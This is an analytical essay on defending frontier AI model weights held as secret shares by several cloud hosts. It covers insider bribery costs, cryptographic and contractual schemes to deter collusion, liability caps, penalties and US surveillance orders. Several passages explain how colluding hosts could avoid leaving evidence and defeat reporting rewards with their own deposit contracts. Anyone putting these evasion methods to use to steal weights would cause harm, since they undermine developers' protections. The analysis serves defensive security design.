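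These figures are uncertain because they come from a lawsuit by five customers, as Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* notes, and they are hard to reconcile. One agent allegedly had data on more than 10,000 customers on her phone. At $200 a photograph, that would have earned her $2 million, four times the $500,000 estimate for the whole scheme. The estimate is a minimum, so the figures could both be true, but the total would then be much higher.

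Even so, the bribes were tiny compared with the damage, around 1/800 of it if $500,000 is right. The model also implies small bribes. If 100 agents together earned $500,000 a year, each earned about $5,000, so losing 20 years' pay would cost an agent $100,000. At a 15% chance of getting caught, about $18,000 would be enough to tempt one of them. That amount doesn't depend on what the data was worth to the thieves, which only affects whether they make the offer.

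Bribing an engineer at a cloud company would cost far more than bribing a support agent in Indore, perhaps a few hundred times as much. The engineer's job is also harder. The agents could photograph data that was already on their screens for work, but a share is several terabytes of random-looking numbers, too much to photograph. An engineer would have to copy it across the network or carry it out on disks, and a careful host would watch for both.

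The AI cases show insiders taking great personal risks, often without a bribe. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and data centres to his personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then began founding his own company and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's technology. He stood to gain a career and a stake in a company. A buyer could offer a host's engineer the same, which would be harder to trace than cash.

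Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, almost two years after he began copying. A thief may hand over weights long before being caught, and the buyer will have had most of the benefit by the time the thief is caught.

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with bugging an executive conference room to capture confidential conversations about the company's technology (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). He hasn't been convicted. If the allegation is true, someone with a well-paid job took a serious risk for information worth much less than a frontier model.

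None of these people stole weights, and none needed an accomplice at a second company. Splitting the weights means the buyer has to find two willing people, either of whom might report the offer, but it only doubles a price that was small to start with. Hosts could raise the price further by preventing any single employee from copying a share. If two people at each host had to cooperate, the buyer would need four, and the price at F = $20 million would rise to about $14 million. Each extra person might also refuse or talk, which probably protects the weights more than the extra $7 million does.

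## How share holders who distrust each other can make a deal, and how it can be broken

A buyer may find a willing person at each of two hosts, but those two people have little reason to trust each other. Designers of two-server protocols often rely on this distrust. *MORSE* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which describes a way to compute on data split between two clouds, argues that a host that reveals its share gives the other host evidence of the leak. The other host could then use data privacy law against it and take over its customers. Because both hosts face this risk, the paper concludes that they will not collude.

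This argument fits a host that gives up its share and gets nothing back. In a real deal both hosts would give something up, so each would hold evidence against the other. A host that reported its partner would then expose itself too. Such evidence can hold a deal together as easily as prevent one. The argument also assumes that the evidence exists and would convince an outsider.

### How colluders avoid leaving evidence

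Suppose host A sends its share, 82, to host B. B can add its own share, 55, and check that the resulting weights produce a working model, but it will struggle to prove to a judge that the 82 came from A. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust et al., 2024) points out that with ordinary secret sharing, the dealer can't tell that the holders have colluded.

One obvious fix is for the owner to attach a digital signature to each share, a code that only the owner can produce but anyone can check. If B has A's signed share, that is meant to prove A leaked it. Dziembowski and colleagues point out that A can send B the share without the signature, and that the owner, who knows every share and signature, could work with B to frame A.

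The bare number is still some evidence against A, because the owner dealt the 82 and would recognise it, and B could never guess a real share, which is several terabytes long. That might be enough for the owner to drop A as a host. But if B had stolen the complete weights from somewhere else, it could have calculated A's share by subtracting its own, so A could plausibly deny having given it to B.

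Colluders can also combine their shares inside MPC. Each enters its share as a private input, and the protocol reveals only the result they want, so neither sees the other's share. If two hosts choose to reveal the full set of weights, though, each can subtract its own share to get its partner's. If they only want the model's answers to their own prompts, neither learns anything it could show a judge.

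Selling to an outside buyer is a simpler way for A and B to avoid giving each other evidence. If each sends its share to the buyer, neither host ever holds the other's.

### Contracts that reward betrayal

If the evidence doesn't arise by itself, the owner can try paying share holders to betray each other. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, worked this out for a different problem. A client pays two clouds to do the same calculation and compares their answers instead of checking the work itself. This fails if the clouds agree on the same wrong answer.

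The "Prisoner's contract" is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a public record that many computers keep jointly) that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. Each cloud first pays a deposit. If the clouds' answers match, the client pays both clouds and they get their deposits back. If the answers differ, a trusted third party redoes the calculation. A cloud that cheated loses its deposit, and the honest one receives what remains of it after the third party's fee.

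Say the client pays each cloud $10, the calculation costs a cloud $6, the third party charges $25 and the deposit is $40. Honesty is the best choice only if the deposit exceeds the cost plus the fee, which is $31 here.

But the clouds can write their own contract, the "Colluder's contract", in which one cloud offers the other a bribe, say $1, and each puts down a second deposit, say $60. A cloud that departs from the agreed wrong answer forfeits its second deposit to the other. The contract also holds the bribe, which makes it a trustless bribe: neither cloud has to trust the other to pay. The table shows what the bribed cloud ends up with.

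| What the two clouds do | Client's contract alone | With the clouds' own contract too |
|---|---|---|
| Both compute honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Both give the agreed wrong answer | $10 | $11 |
| The bribed cloud is honest, its partner cheats | $19 | −$41 |
| The bribed cloud cheats, its partner is honest | −$40 | $21 |

Under the client's contract alone, each cloud does better by being honest, whatever the other does. A second contract, in which one cloud bribes the other, makes cheating the better choice for both, again whatever the other does.

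Dong and colleagues answer with a third contract, the "Traitor's contract". It lets only one cloud report the deal to the client, and that cloud still gives the agreed wrong answer. Because it has kept its promise to its partner, it doesn't lose its second deposit. The client forgives it, pays it a reward and punishes the partner. Both clouds can foresee this, so neither wants to propose a deal. The contract also penalises a cloud that invents a report.

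This doesn't carry over directly to secret weights. Dong and colleagues consider only whether the answers are correct, not whether the data stays secret, and the third party catches cheating by redoing the calculation. Two hosts that copy the weights still give correct answers, so this check wouldn't detect the copying. The analysis also leaves out bribes from outsiders, the main worry for a frontier model, though Dong and colleagues suggest raising the deposit to cover such gains.

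### Shares that incriminate whoever combines them

Dziembowski and colleagues tried to design shares that create evidence whenever someone combines them illegally. Their scheme, secret sharing with snitching, relies on hash functions, which scramble an input into a short code. An ordinary computer can calculate hashes quickly, but doing so inside MPC is very slow because hash functions have no algebraic structure for the protocol to exploit. Dziembowski and colleagues assume that nobody can do all the hashing inside MPC fast enough, so at least one colluder has to hash on its own machine. The list of inputs it hashed can then prove that another holder took part.

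The owner would use the scheme in four steps:

1. It sets up a smart contract to act as judge.
2. Each host puts a deposit into the contract for a fixed period.
3. The owner deals the shares once all the deposits have arrived.
4. If a colluder provides valid evidence against another host before a deadline, the contract confiscates that host's deposit.

Signed shares let an owner frame a host. Dziembowski and colleagues prove that in this scheme, even an owner working with all the other hosts has only a negligible chance of producing evidence against a host that followed the rules.

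The scheme guarantees that at least one colluder can report, but not that all can. The colluders might send everything to one leader, who would then have the only evidence. With two hosts, the one that sends its share would have to trust the one that receives it, so it would want a guarantee before agreeing.

The bigger obstacle for frontier weights is that hosts need to compute on their shares constantly. Dziembowski and colleagues designed the scheme to catch people who use MPC to learn even partial information about the secret. A model's answer is partial information about its weights, so serving a customer would look like an attack. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty for a key that signs payments. Holders of snitching shares can't sign with MPC unless they first reveal the key to one of them. By the same reasoning, hosts couldn't run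 the model until one of them had the weights, so the scheme might protect an idle backup but not the copy that serves users.

The deadline is awkward even for a backup. Dziembowski and colleagues have in mind secrets that become public on an agreed date, such as sealed bids or votes that trustees open after the polls close. Evidence of early opening is meaningless after that date, so the holders can have their deposits back. Weights have no such date, so the hosts would have to leave their deposits in place until the model was no longer worth stealing.

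### A race to report

*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) makes no assumption about how holders collude, because colluders could avoid MPC, for example by having an outside cloud compute on encrypted data. Its schemes check only whether a holder knows something it shouldn't.

In the simplest version, the first holder to prove that it knows something substantial about the secret gets a reward, and all the others pay a penalty. In *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (2021), Mangipudi, Lu and colleagues had already proposed a similar scheme, in which whistle-blowers take the deposits of everyone else guarding a message, though they didn't claim to solve collusion fully.

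Once colluders have recovered the secret, each wants to be the first to report the collusion. A holder that doesn't expect to be first will refuse to join, and if the others need its share, the theft fails.

This only works if at least two holders in every colluding group care about money. With a threshold of t, the simplest mechanism of Gong and colleagues tolerates up to t − 2 malicious holders, including ones willing to harm themselves. It therefore tolerates three at a threshold of five and none at a threshold of two.

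With two hosts, one malicious host is enough to break the scheme. Suppose host A wants to get the weights to a foreign government and doesn't mind losing its deposit, and host B knows that A won't race to report. B can then pool its share with A's, report first, collect the reward and keep a copy of the weights.

The simple mechanism can also penalize innocent hosts. If any two of three hosts can recover the weights and one is malicious, it can collude with a second host, which then reports the collusion. The third host pays a penalty although it did nothing. In general, n − t innocent hosts can end up paying.

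To avoid this, Gong and colleagues propose a second mechanism in which only certain groups of holders can recover the secret. They choose the groups so that a few reporters are enough to identify the rest. In one example, seven holders form seven groups of three, and any two holders share exactly one group. If holders 1 and 4 report, the only group containing both is 1, 4 and 5, so holder 5 pays. Reporting third wouldn't save holder 5, because the rules then penalise the last reporter. A member who expects to be the slowest to report therefore has a reason not to collude.

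Innocent holders never lose money under these rules as long as fewer than t holders are malicious. But the rules stop deterring collusion at an even smaller number of malicious holders than the simple version does. If w reporters are enough to identify a group, the rules deter collusion with at most t − 1 − w malicious holders, which is zero in the example with seven holders. The limit is also zero for any scheme with a threshold of two, because w must be at least one.

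The race's clear advantage over snitching shares is that the hosts can hold ordinary shares and keep running the model. However, knowing the secret counts as proof of collusion, and the owner of a model knows its own weights. The owner could give them to host B, have B accuse host A, and split the reward. Kelkar and colleagues describe this problem for people who keep a copy of a key they have asked others to guard, and leave it for future work. Letting only holders report doesn't solve it, because the owner can pass the key to one of them.

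A large developer may have too much to lose to try this, but a host would still worry before depositing a billion dollars. It would also worry that someone could steal the weights from the owner's network and sell them to the other host, which could then make the same accusation.

### Colluders who post deposits of their own

Even if a scheme gets the evidence right, colluders can design a contract around its rewards and penalties, because the owner has to publish these before anyone colludes. Kelkar and colleagues call this smart collusion. Each colluder puts down a deposit, and the contract destroys some or all of the deposits if anyone reports the collusion. Anonymous reporting doesn't help, since the contract can destroy everyone's deposit, and neither does the owner being able to identify every colluder.

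The Colluder's contract of Dong and colleagues is an early example, but it punishes a wrong move in one particular game. Kelkar and colleagues prove that no reporting scheme is safe against unlimited deposits if the colluders can attach any penalties they like to the number of reports. If n hosts each deposited D, a reporter can win at most all n deposits, including its own, so it gains at most (n − 1) × D. A host has no reason to report if it would lose at least that much under the colluders' contract.

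An owner can still make the colluders' deposits expensive, using a scheme from Kelkar and colleagues. The owner takes a deposit from each host equal to V, each colluder's gain from the theft, plus an extra amount γ and a negligible sum to break ties. If there is exactly one report, the reporter gets all the deposits. If there are two or more, everyone loses their deposit and nobody gets a reward.

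The scheme holds as long as no colluder has more than (t − 1) × γ at stake in the colluders' contract. That limit comes from the cheapest way to beat the scheme, in which the colluders choose one member to report and collect all the deposits. Each of the others has gained V from the theft and lost V + γ, so the reporter has to pay them back γ each, or (t − 1) × γ in total. If the reporter's own deposit with the colluders is bigger than that, it has a reason to keep its promise to repay them. The money then stays within the group, and the colluders keep the weights.

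Suppose the stolen weights are worth $2 billion in total, every host's share is needed, and γ is $100 million.

| | Two hosts (t = 2) | Five hosts (t = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per colluder (V) | $1 billion | $400 million |
| Owner's deposit from each host | $1.1 billion | $500 million |
| Colluders' deposits the scheme withstands | Up to $100 million | Up to $400 million |
| Colluders' deposits that silence every host | $1.1 billion | $2 billion |

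In Kelkar and colleagues' summary of their result, a deposit of D per party protects against colluders' deposits of up to roughly (t − 1) × D. This approximation is good when the part of D above the gain from stealing is much larger than the gain itself. In their example, 1,000 participants who each add $1,000 protect against colluders' deposits of roughly $1 million. With frontier weights, most of D only offsets the gain from the theft, and only the extra $100 million is multiplied.

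Each extra dollar of deposit that the owner demands requires one more dollar from the colluders if there are two hosts, and four more if there are five. With two hosts, the deposit that beats the scheme is always smaller than the one each host has already paid. In the five-host example, γ would have to exceed about $133 million for the colluders' deposits to be larger than those the owner demands.

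The owner also has to know V, and the estimate for a rival laboratory is wide, at $1–6 billion. If the weights in the two-host example were worth $3 billion instead of $2 billion, each host would gain $1.5 billion. Even a host that lost its entire $1.1 billion deposit would still gain $400 million, and the colluders wouldn't need a contract of their own. Kelkar and colleagues think it may be impossible to build a good scheme where the gain from colluding can change suddenly.

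Smart collusion also ties up the colluders' money. They get their deposits back if the deal holds, but only once a report can no longer earn a reward. Otherwise a host could recover its deposit and then report. Borrowing doesn't solve this, as Kelkar and colleagues note, because the lender then bears the risk and has little reason to lend. An engineer selling a share for a few million dollars couldn't find $100 million. A cloud company could, but it might have trouble explaining the deposit to its auditors. However, the engineer's employer, not the engineer, would have a deposit with the owner, so the engineer has less to fear from a report.

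Kelkar and colleagues find one case where the owner wins outright. Suppose the servers run a permanent service and record every request publicly, but also sell service off the record. A customer can prove this by showing a result that isn't in the record. To keep a customer quiet permanently, the servers would have to hold its deposit forever, which no customer is likely to accept.

That would be useful against hosts that sell unapproved access to a model. But the proof only works if anyone can check that the result is genuine, as with a digital signature. A language model's answer doesn't include such a check, and if the servers have to provide a separate proof, they can leave it out. The owner could rerun the prompt on its own copy of the model, but a judge would have to take the owner's word for the result.

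### Who hands over a share first

These games leave out how colluders form a coalition, which may be the hardest step for real colluders. Kelkar and colleagues assume that if all the players choose to collude, each receives its gain, and they leave to future work how colluders propose, join or abandon a coalition.

Two hosts who distrust each other have trouble exchanging shares. If A sends its share, 82, first, B can recover the weights and has no reason to send its own share, 55. The Colluder's contract avoids this problem because both clouds' answers end up in the client's contract, where the program can check them. But hosts exchange shares privately, so a public program can't check whether a share arrived or was genuine.

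A buyer has the same problem with each host, since it doesn't want to pay for terabytes of random numbers and the host doesn't want to send its real share without being sure of the money. Under a rule that rewards knowledge of the weights, neither host could collect by reporting the buyer's offer, because neither has seen the complete weights. Once the buyer has both shares, it can reconstruct the weights. If the owner accepts reports from outsiders, the buyer could then claim the hosts' deposits while keeping the weights. That should make hosts wary of selling, although a government that wanted the theft to stay secret would probably not report it.

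### One adversary with a full threshold

All of the owner's options here require at least two colluders with different interests. Dziembowski and colleagues limit each adversary to fewer than t holders, because one that controls t already knows the secret without colluding with anyone. Gong and colleagues call the situation hopeless once t holders are malicious. Kelkar and colleagues assume that every player seeks its own profit.

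No reward can deter a government that orders both hosts to hand over their shares, or an attacker who breaks into both through the same flaw. A company that owns both hosts would be paying any reward with its own money.

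## Bonds, contracts and legal liability as deterrents

Rewards for reporting only work if some colluder would rather report than keep quiet. An owner can also try to deter hosts who would never report each other, by making them lose more if caught than they would gain by pooling. The loss could be a forfeited deposit, a contractual penalty, damages from a lawsuit or a criminal sentence. How large it must be depends on how long the stolen material stays useful.

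### The exposure a lasting leak requires

Lin and colleagues studied cases such as a blockchain committee that keeps trades encrypted until it has fixed their order. The committee can sell its key in any period, and the buyer can then read everything the key still opens. Lin and colleagues proved that selling doesn't pay if and only if the group stands to lose at least the discounted value of everything one leak unlocks, counted from the moment when a leak would be worth most.

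If a leaked key works forever, each period's data is worth v, and the group values a dollar next period at δ dollars today, the leak is worth v + δv + δ²v + …, or v/(1 − δ). In the paper's example, v is $50,000 and δ is 0.95, so deterring the leak requires an expected penalty of $1 million. If the committee changes its key every period, the buyer gets only one period's data and $50,000 is enough. Changing the key every four periods requires about $185,000. A $500,000 fine with a 40% chance of getting caught gives an expected penalty of $200,000, which is just enough to deter a four-period leak but a fifth of what a permanent leak requires.

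Model owners can't change the key in this way, because dealing fresh shares doesn't protect weights that the hosts have already pooled. The stolen model loses value only as better ones come out, which has the same effect in the formula as discounting.

If a stolen model is worth $1 billion in the first month and loses 15% of its value every month, its total value is $1 billion / 0.15, or about $6.7 billion. Colluders who were certain to pay that much would gain nothing. If they are caught only 15% of the time, the penalty has to be $6.7 billion / 0.15, or about $44 billion, to cancel their expected gain. A smaller penalty might deter executives who fear even a small chance of ruin.

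The $1 billion is deliberately high because Lin and colleagues advise using an upper bound for the value and a lower bound for the exposure, and a state may value a model far more than a rival laboratory does. The earlier estimate for a rival laboratory was about $190 million in the first month, which would require a penalty of $1.3 billion if detection were certain, or $8.4 billion at a 15% chance of getting caught.

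The penalty can shrink as the model ages. After a year, the model in the example would be worth $142 million a month, and the penalty needed would fall from $44 billion to $6.3 billion.

Two of the paper's assumptions may fail for weights, and either failure would raise the penalty needed to deter collusion. The paper assumes that a leak becomes public and the leakers lose their role, but hosts that collude in secret keep their role and can steal the next model as well. If each new model kept the value of the stolen weights at $1 billion a month, and the colluders discounted future money by 1% a month, the total value would be $100 billion, although each new theft would also be another chance to catch them. The paper also assumes that the hidden data would soon have become public anyway, so the buyer gains only a head start. For data that nobody ever plans to release, Lin and colleagues call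 their threshold a lower bound.

### Dividing the burden among hosts

The owner also has to decide how large a deposit each host should put at risk. Lin and colleagues treat this as a linear program, which finds the cheapest deposits that meet a list of minimum requirements. For every group of hosts that could recover the secret, the members' deposits must add up to at least the value of a leak. For weights, that value is the same however many hosts join, so the smallest groups determine how large the deposits must be.

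The table applies this to the $44 billion example, with equal deposits.

| Arrangement | Deposit per host | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two hosts, both shares needed | $22.2 billion | $44.4 billion |
| Three hosts, all shares needed | $14.8 billion | $44.4 billion |
| Three hosts, any two shares enough | $22.2 billion | $66.7 billion |
| Five hosts, any three shares enough | $14.8 billion | $74.1 billion |

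When every share is needed to recover the weights, the hosts can split the total bond however they like, and one large host could post nearly all of it. They lose that freedom when fewer shares are enough. If any two of three hosts can recover the weights and one can afford only $10 billion, each of the other two has to post $34.4 billion, which raises the total to about $79 billion.

This assumes that every colluder pays. If investigators can identify only one of two hosts, only that host's deposit counts.

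### Who could post the money

Amazon, Microsoft and Google could probably raise $22 billion each, though doing so would compete with their spending on data centres. A specialist like CoreWeave, which pays for much of its equipment with debt, almost certainly couldn't. Large deposits would therefore push the owner back towards the companies that train rival models.

Locking up capital also costs money every year. A host could keep the deposit in safe government bonds, so it would lose only the difference between the interest they earn and its own cost of funding. If that difference is 5 percentage points, locking up $44.4 billion costs $2.2 billion a year. If the deposit shrank as the model lost value, the first year's cost would fall to about $1.1 billion. The hosts would pass this cost on to the owner in their fees.

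A surety is a company that promises to pay if its client doesn't, and then recovers the money from the client. A host that used one would tie up less cash and still have the same reason to behave. But sureties limit how much they risk on one client, so covering $22 billion would probably take a large group of them.

With insurance, the insurer pays for the loss and the host keeps its money. The largest cyber policies rarely exceed about $1 billion in total, and insurers generally don't cover an insured company's deliberate wrongdoing. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has also required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude at least the most damaging state-backed attacks. Insurance could compensate an owner for part of the loss from an accidental leak, but it would do little to deter a deliberate one.

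### What cloud contracts provide

Standard cloud contracts cap liability far below these sums. AWS (2026) limits its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, except where the law forbids a limit. It also excludes lost profits and "the value of your content", which is most of a model owner's loss. Microsoft's online subscription agreement, last updated in 2019, has a similar 12-month limit but lifts it for violations of the other party's intellectual property rights. An owner could argue that copying its weights is such a violation.

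For a 12-month limit to reach $22.2 billion per host, the owner would have to pay each host that much every year. By comparison, CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its contracts with OpenAI, which cover several years, at about $22.4 billion.

Large customers can negotiate better terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI caps liability at a redacted amount, but the cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct, gross negligence or breaches of confidentiality. So on paper, CoreWeave would face unlimited liability for deliberately copying OpenAI's data. A separate redacted cap applies to failures to meet the agreed security standards.

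CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta looks similar but may protect the customer less. It also excludes confidentiality breaches from the liability cap, but the companies agreed that breaches of the data and security sections don't count as confidentiality breaches. Those sections forbid CoreWeave from accessing or sharing what Meta stores, so a claim for copied weights could be capped. Meta would have a good counterargument, since New York law governs the contract and New York courts generally won't enforce a cap that shields intentional wrongdoing.

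That reply is weaker if a bribed employee copied the data without the company's knowledge. The owner would then have to show that the host's own precautions fell short. Under the OpenAI contract, the cap would apply or not depending on whether a court treated the copying as a security failure or a breach of confidentiality.

Neither contract deals with secret shares. A host could argue that a single share is just random numbers and that the owner's loss came from whoever supplied the other one. The owner could avoid that argument by fixing in advance what a host owes for leaking its share. But American courts enforce such a sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, not a punishment. Raising the sum from $6.7 billion to $44 billion because thieves seldom get caught looks a lot like a punishment. The owner would do better to justify the sum by its own loss, which can be much larger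 than the thief's gain. For example, a 7.5% fall in Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value would be more than $110 billion. That figure is easier to defend after a public leak than after a quiet sale to one buyer.

### What courts can impose

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner of a stolen trade secret recover its losses and any further gain the thief made. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the judge can add up to twice that amount. A company convicted of economic espionage can be fined up to three times what the secret was worth to it, including the research costs it avoided.

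If a court valued the theft at $6.7 billion and imposed both maximums, the colluders would lose $40 billion. That would be enough to deter them if the chance of getting caught was at least one in six, close to the 15% in the example.

Criminal penalties for trade-secret theft can be much smaller than the value of the technology involved. In 2020, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft over memory-chip technology from the American company Micron. Prosecutors had valued the technology in the wider case at up to $8.75 billion, but UMC's fine was $60 million, less than 1% of that. Civil awards can be larger. In 2022, a Virginia jury awarded the software company Appian about $2 billion against its rival Pegasystems, but an appeals court overturned the award in 2024.

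The next table compares these penalties with the $6.7 billion prize. The reputational losses are based on the 7.5% fall in company value that Shamis and colleagues assumed, and the contract figure is CoreWeave's $22.4 billion spread over five years.

| Penalty for two colluders | Total | Chance of getting caught needed to deter them |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reputation, companies worth $1.8 trillion each | $270 billion | 2.5% |
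| Maximum damages and maximum fine | $40 billion | 17% |
| Maximum damages only | $20 billion | 33% |
| Lost reputation, companies worth $100 billion each | $15 billion | 44% |
| A year's fees at $4.5 billion per host | $9 billion | 74% |
| A fine like UMC's for each host | $0.12 billion | Not enough even if certain |
| $20 million personal loss for each of two employees | $0.04 billion | Not enough even if certain |

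The first row gives the best argument for relying on deterrence, because even a one-in-forty chance of getting caught should deter two of the largest cloud companies without any bond. An owner that chose such hosts could work on making discovery more likely instead of collecting deposits. The last row shows the main weakness of that argument, which is that a bribed employee doesn't bear the company's losses.

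Liability can still affect employees indirectly. If a host owed $22 billion whenever its share leaked, whoever was to blame, cutting the risk of a leak by a tenth of a percentage point would save it $22 million on average, which would justify paying for a lot of extra staff checks and monitoring. However, the host would also have a strong reason to hide any leak it discovered. The owner should therefore forgive much of the debt if the host reports promptly, much as US antitrust authorities spare the first cartel member to confess from prosecution.

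### Rewards for whistleblowers

Rewards are a cheaper way to make discovery more likely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, and its biggest award, in 2023, was about $279 million. It pays only for reports of securities violations, so a report of stolen weights would qualify only if the case also involved such a violation, such as a listed company misleading its investors about the theft. The State Department offers up to $10 million for information on certain cyberattacks directed by foreign governments.

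An owner could offer its own reward, such as $50 million to a colleague who reports the copying, which would cost nothing unless there was a theft to report. If rewards doubled the chance of getting caught to 30%, the penalty needed in the example would fall from $44 billion to $22 billion. To prevent employees from collecting both the bribe and the reward, the owner would have to exclude people who took part, or pay them only for reporting an offer before they handed anything over.

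### What would count as proof

Automatic deposits avoid courts by relying on simple evidence, such as possession of the leaked key in the scheme that Mangipudi and colleagues propose. Yakira and colleagues' scheme also lets anyone with a deposit submit evidence of collusion, but the evidence can't identify the colluders, so the program that holds the deposits destroys all of them except for the informer's reward. The scheme doesn't accept a participant's private share as evidence against that participant, because colluders who had recovered the whole secret could use that secret to frame honest participants.

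A court would want to know which host was responsible. An exact copy of the weights held by an outsider would prove a leak, since nobody could arrive at billions of identical numbers by chance. But the copy could have come from the owner instead of the hosts, so the owner would need other evidence, such as access logs, payment records, messages or testimony from a participant.

A civil plaintiff only has to show that a host was more likely than not involved. Criminal prosecutors have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, and they can fail even when a co-defendant has pleaded guilty. In 2024, an American judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed company, although UMC, its partner on memory chips, had pleaded guilty in the same case.

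The owner and hosts could agree in advance on a lower standard of proof, for example by having an arbitrator decide and by counting missing logs as evidence against the host responsible for them. A host that wanted the contract might accept this if its liability were capped, but it would be much less likely to do so if it could be liable for $22 billion, especially since the owner could falsely incriminate it.

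### When a government is behind the pooling

All of these penalties deter collusion only if the colluders bear the loss. A state that wants the weights can promise to cover a host's fines and damages, or prevent them if it controls the courts. It can also protect the host afterwards. In 2008, the US Congress ended dozens of lawsuits against telephone companies by giving them retroactive immunity for helping with the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance.

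A state can also order the host to hand over its share, and the contracts allow for this. AWS may disclose a customer's content to comply with a binding government order, and it promises to notify the customer only if the law allows. Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave isn't liable for a compelled disclosure if it gives whatever notice the law permits and allows OpenAI time to respond. Its contract with Meta has a similar clause.

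An owner could insist that the host forfeit its bond even if it is legally ordered to hand over its share. The host would then have a strong reason to fight the order in court, but it would have to comply if it lost.

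## Government orders to several hosts, and shares spread across countries

A government that wants a model's weights can serve each host with a separate order, which avoids the trust problems that two dishonest hosts face. Host A hands over its share, 82, host B hands over its share, 55, and an official adds them. If both orders forbid disclosure, neither host needs to know that the other received one, and the owner may never learn of either order.

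To do this lawfully, a government needs authority over enough hosts to reach the threshold, and a law that covers the shares. The United States easily meets the first requirement, because all five companies that could plausibly host a share at commercial speed are American. Finding a law that covers the weights is harder. The table lists the main candidate laws.

| American power | Who can receive the order | Does it reach a share? | Secrecy | Who can object |
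|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 directive | Communications and cloud companies, and firms with access to their equipment | Probably only if the owner is foreign | Part of the directive | The company, in a secret court |
| National security letter | Mainly phone and internet companies | No, only customer records | A gag, if the FBI certifies a risk | The company, in federal court |
| Warrant with an assistance order | Companies holding evidence | Yes, if the weights are evidence of a crime | A gag, if a judge agrees | The company, and the owner if it finds out |
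| Defense Production Act order | Companies under US jurisdiction | Untested | No general gag | The company, in federal court |

### Foreign-intelligence directives

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. Instead, a special court approves the general procedures once a year. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

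The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence then send written directives to companies. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, a company must immediately provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" and protect the secrecy of the collection. The yearly application doesn't have to name the places where collection will happen. A company can challenge a directive before the court, but its customer usually doesn't know about it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), only the government takes part when the court reviews the government's targeting.

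Section 702 has covered large cloud companies from the start because it applies to companies that offer computing or storage to the public. Since Congress broadened the law in 2024, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* have also included any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or may be used to do so, along with that provider's "custodian". This addition exempts only places like hotels, homes and restaurants.

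Congress was responding to a court defeat for the government. According to the law firm ZwillGen, two surveillance courts had ruled that whether a company counts as a provider depends on the service it provides. ZwillGen explains in another commentary that the courts appear to have excluded firms that merely have access to equipment. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, notes that the New York Times identified the firm in question as a data centre for cloud computing, and says officials drafted the new wording broadly to hide which kind of firm they meant.

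Under the wider definition, the government may not have to approach a host to get its share of the weights. If host B keeps its machines in another company's building, an agency could serve an order on the building's operator, and B might never find out. Encrypted disks would help B because the operator wouldn't have the key, but they help less against someone who can tamper with a machine while it is computing.

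In April 2024 Garland (2024), then Attorney General, promised the Senate in a letter that the Justice Department would apply the new wording only to the type of provider in the court case. He described the number of such companies as "extremely small" and promised Congress a classified list and a report every six months. A statement in the Congressional Record (2024) describes the same intention. But the limit isn't in the statute, and Goitein (2026), a critic of the law, told Congress that the government can now compel "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. Even if every administration keeps the promise, it won't help hosts much. If the New York Times was right, the promise exempts landlords and repair firms but not cloud data centres, where the shares would be.

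The rules on targets protect an American owner much better. The law forbids deliberately targeting anyone in the United States, or any US person anywhere, and "person" includes companies. The Justice Department wrote in its letter that using the new definition to target a business inside the country would be unlawful. So Section 702 gives the government no straightforward way to collect the weights of OpenAI or Anthropic.

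A foreign developer has no such protection. Suppose a laboratory in Paris gives one share to Amazon and one to Microsoft. It is a foreign company abroad, and both hosts are American providers. The US government would have to argue that a stored share is a communication and that the weights are foreign intelligence. The second argument isn't far-fetched, because the legal definition covers information about foreign territory that relates to American national defence. No public ruling settles either question. Splitting the weights this way would protect the laboratory from a thief inside either cloud, but would give it little protection from the US government.

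Government orders for user data could also bring shares together. A foreigner abroad who uses an American model is a lawful surveillance target, and the hosts hold that person's prompts as shares, so an agency could lawfully ask both hosts for their shares of the prompts and answers. The agency would have no legal need for the weights, but the hosts would have to build a way to send matching shares to the same place, and somebody could later use it to collect other shares, including those of the weights.

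Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but this has changed little so far. Directives issued before then stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits, and those that refuse still risk contempt. In 2008 the surveillance court enforced a directive even though the earlier law it was issued under had since expired. The current approval dates from March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An ordinary foreign AI company wouldn't normally qualify.

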